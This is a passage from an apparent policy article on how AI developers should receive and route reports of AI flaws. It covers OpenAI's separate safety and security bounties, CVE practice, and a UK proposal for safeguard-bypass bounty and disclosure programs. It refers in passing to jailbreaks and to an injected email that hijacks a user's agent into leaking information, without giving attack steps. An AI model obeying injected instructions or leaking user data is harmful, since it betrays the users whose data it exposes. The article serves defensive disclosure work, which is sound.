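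Developers need a similar rule for their own staff. At the July forum, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that as findings increase, it gets harder to identify the right product or engineering team for each one. *Policy Pulse* advises disclosure programs to decide how they will receive AI findings before the volume of reports forces them to. If a company waits, reports of every kind may end up going to its security address by default.

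### Separate programs with a way to transfer reports

OpenAI keeps its safety and security bounties separate and reroutes reports between them. Reporters don't have to know which team handles a problem, and OpenAI can still apply different rules to safety and security problems. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI sends jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar problems to other channels, so it can accept those reports without assigning them CVEs.

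The transfers matter for reports like the injected email. OpenAI's safety program pays for reports of attacks that hijack another user's agent and make it leak information, though such attacks also meet the security definition. Safety staff working alone might miss an unprotected data connection that a security engineer would recognize, so both teams may need to work on the same report.

Even a successful transfer might not produce a public CVE. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, not to problems on its own servers. Companies that rely on an affected online agent might therefore need to learn about the problem some other way. Broad flaw reporting doesn't cause this gap, since OpenAI's policy applies to ordinary server vulnerabilities too.

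Two UK agencies proposed another kind of separation in *From bugs to bypasses*, published by the AI Security Institute on September 2, 2025. Kate S of the National Cyber Security Centre and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute suggested borrowing from vulnerability disclosure to deal with attacks on AI safeguards. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they called the paid version a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme and the other a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme. "Safeguard bypass" is a clearer label than "vulnerability" for a jailbreak, because staff can tell from it what the attacker has defeated, and it doesn't imply that any data has leaked.

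The agencies set a precondition that partly answers the dilution objection. They say a developer should first have mature processes for security management and responsible disclosure. Without these, it may mishandle reports of bypasses. It should also review its safeguards and deal with known weaknesses before opening the program. The many vendors that Piao and colleagues found to have no public reporting channel would have basic work to do first.

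According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies also recommended a clear scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers. Separate identifiers would give developers a common name for a jailbreak without using up a CVE number. The agencies warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a program doesn't automatically make a model safer.

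They left open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where a company will deploy the model. A jailbreak may do little harm in a chatbot for children's stories and a great deal in a system that advises chemists. They also asked how organizations could cooperate on attacks that transfer between models. CERT/CC could help with this because it has experience with multi-vendor vulnerabilities, even if it never assigns CVE numbers to those attacks.

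The UK proposal suits the weapons jailbreak best. The security team would still need to handle the injected email, and a developer could use its scope rules to exclude rude text. The proposal doesn't fit the biased hiring recommendation, because no safeguard has failed and no attacker is involved. A developer that wants to hear about such bias needs another way to get reports to people who understand hiring law and can test the model on many applications.
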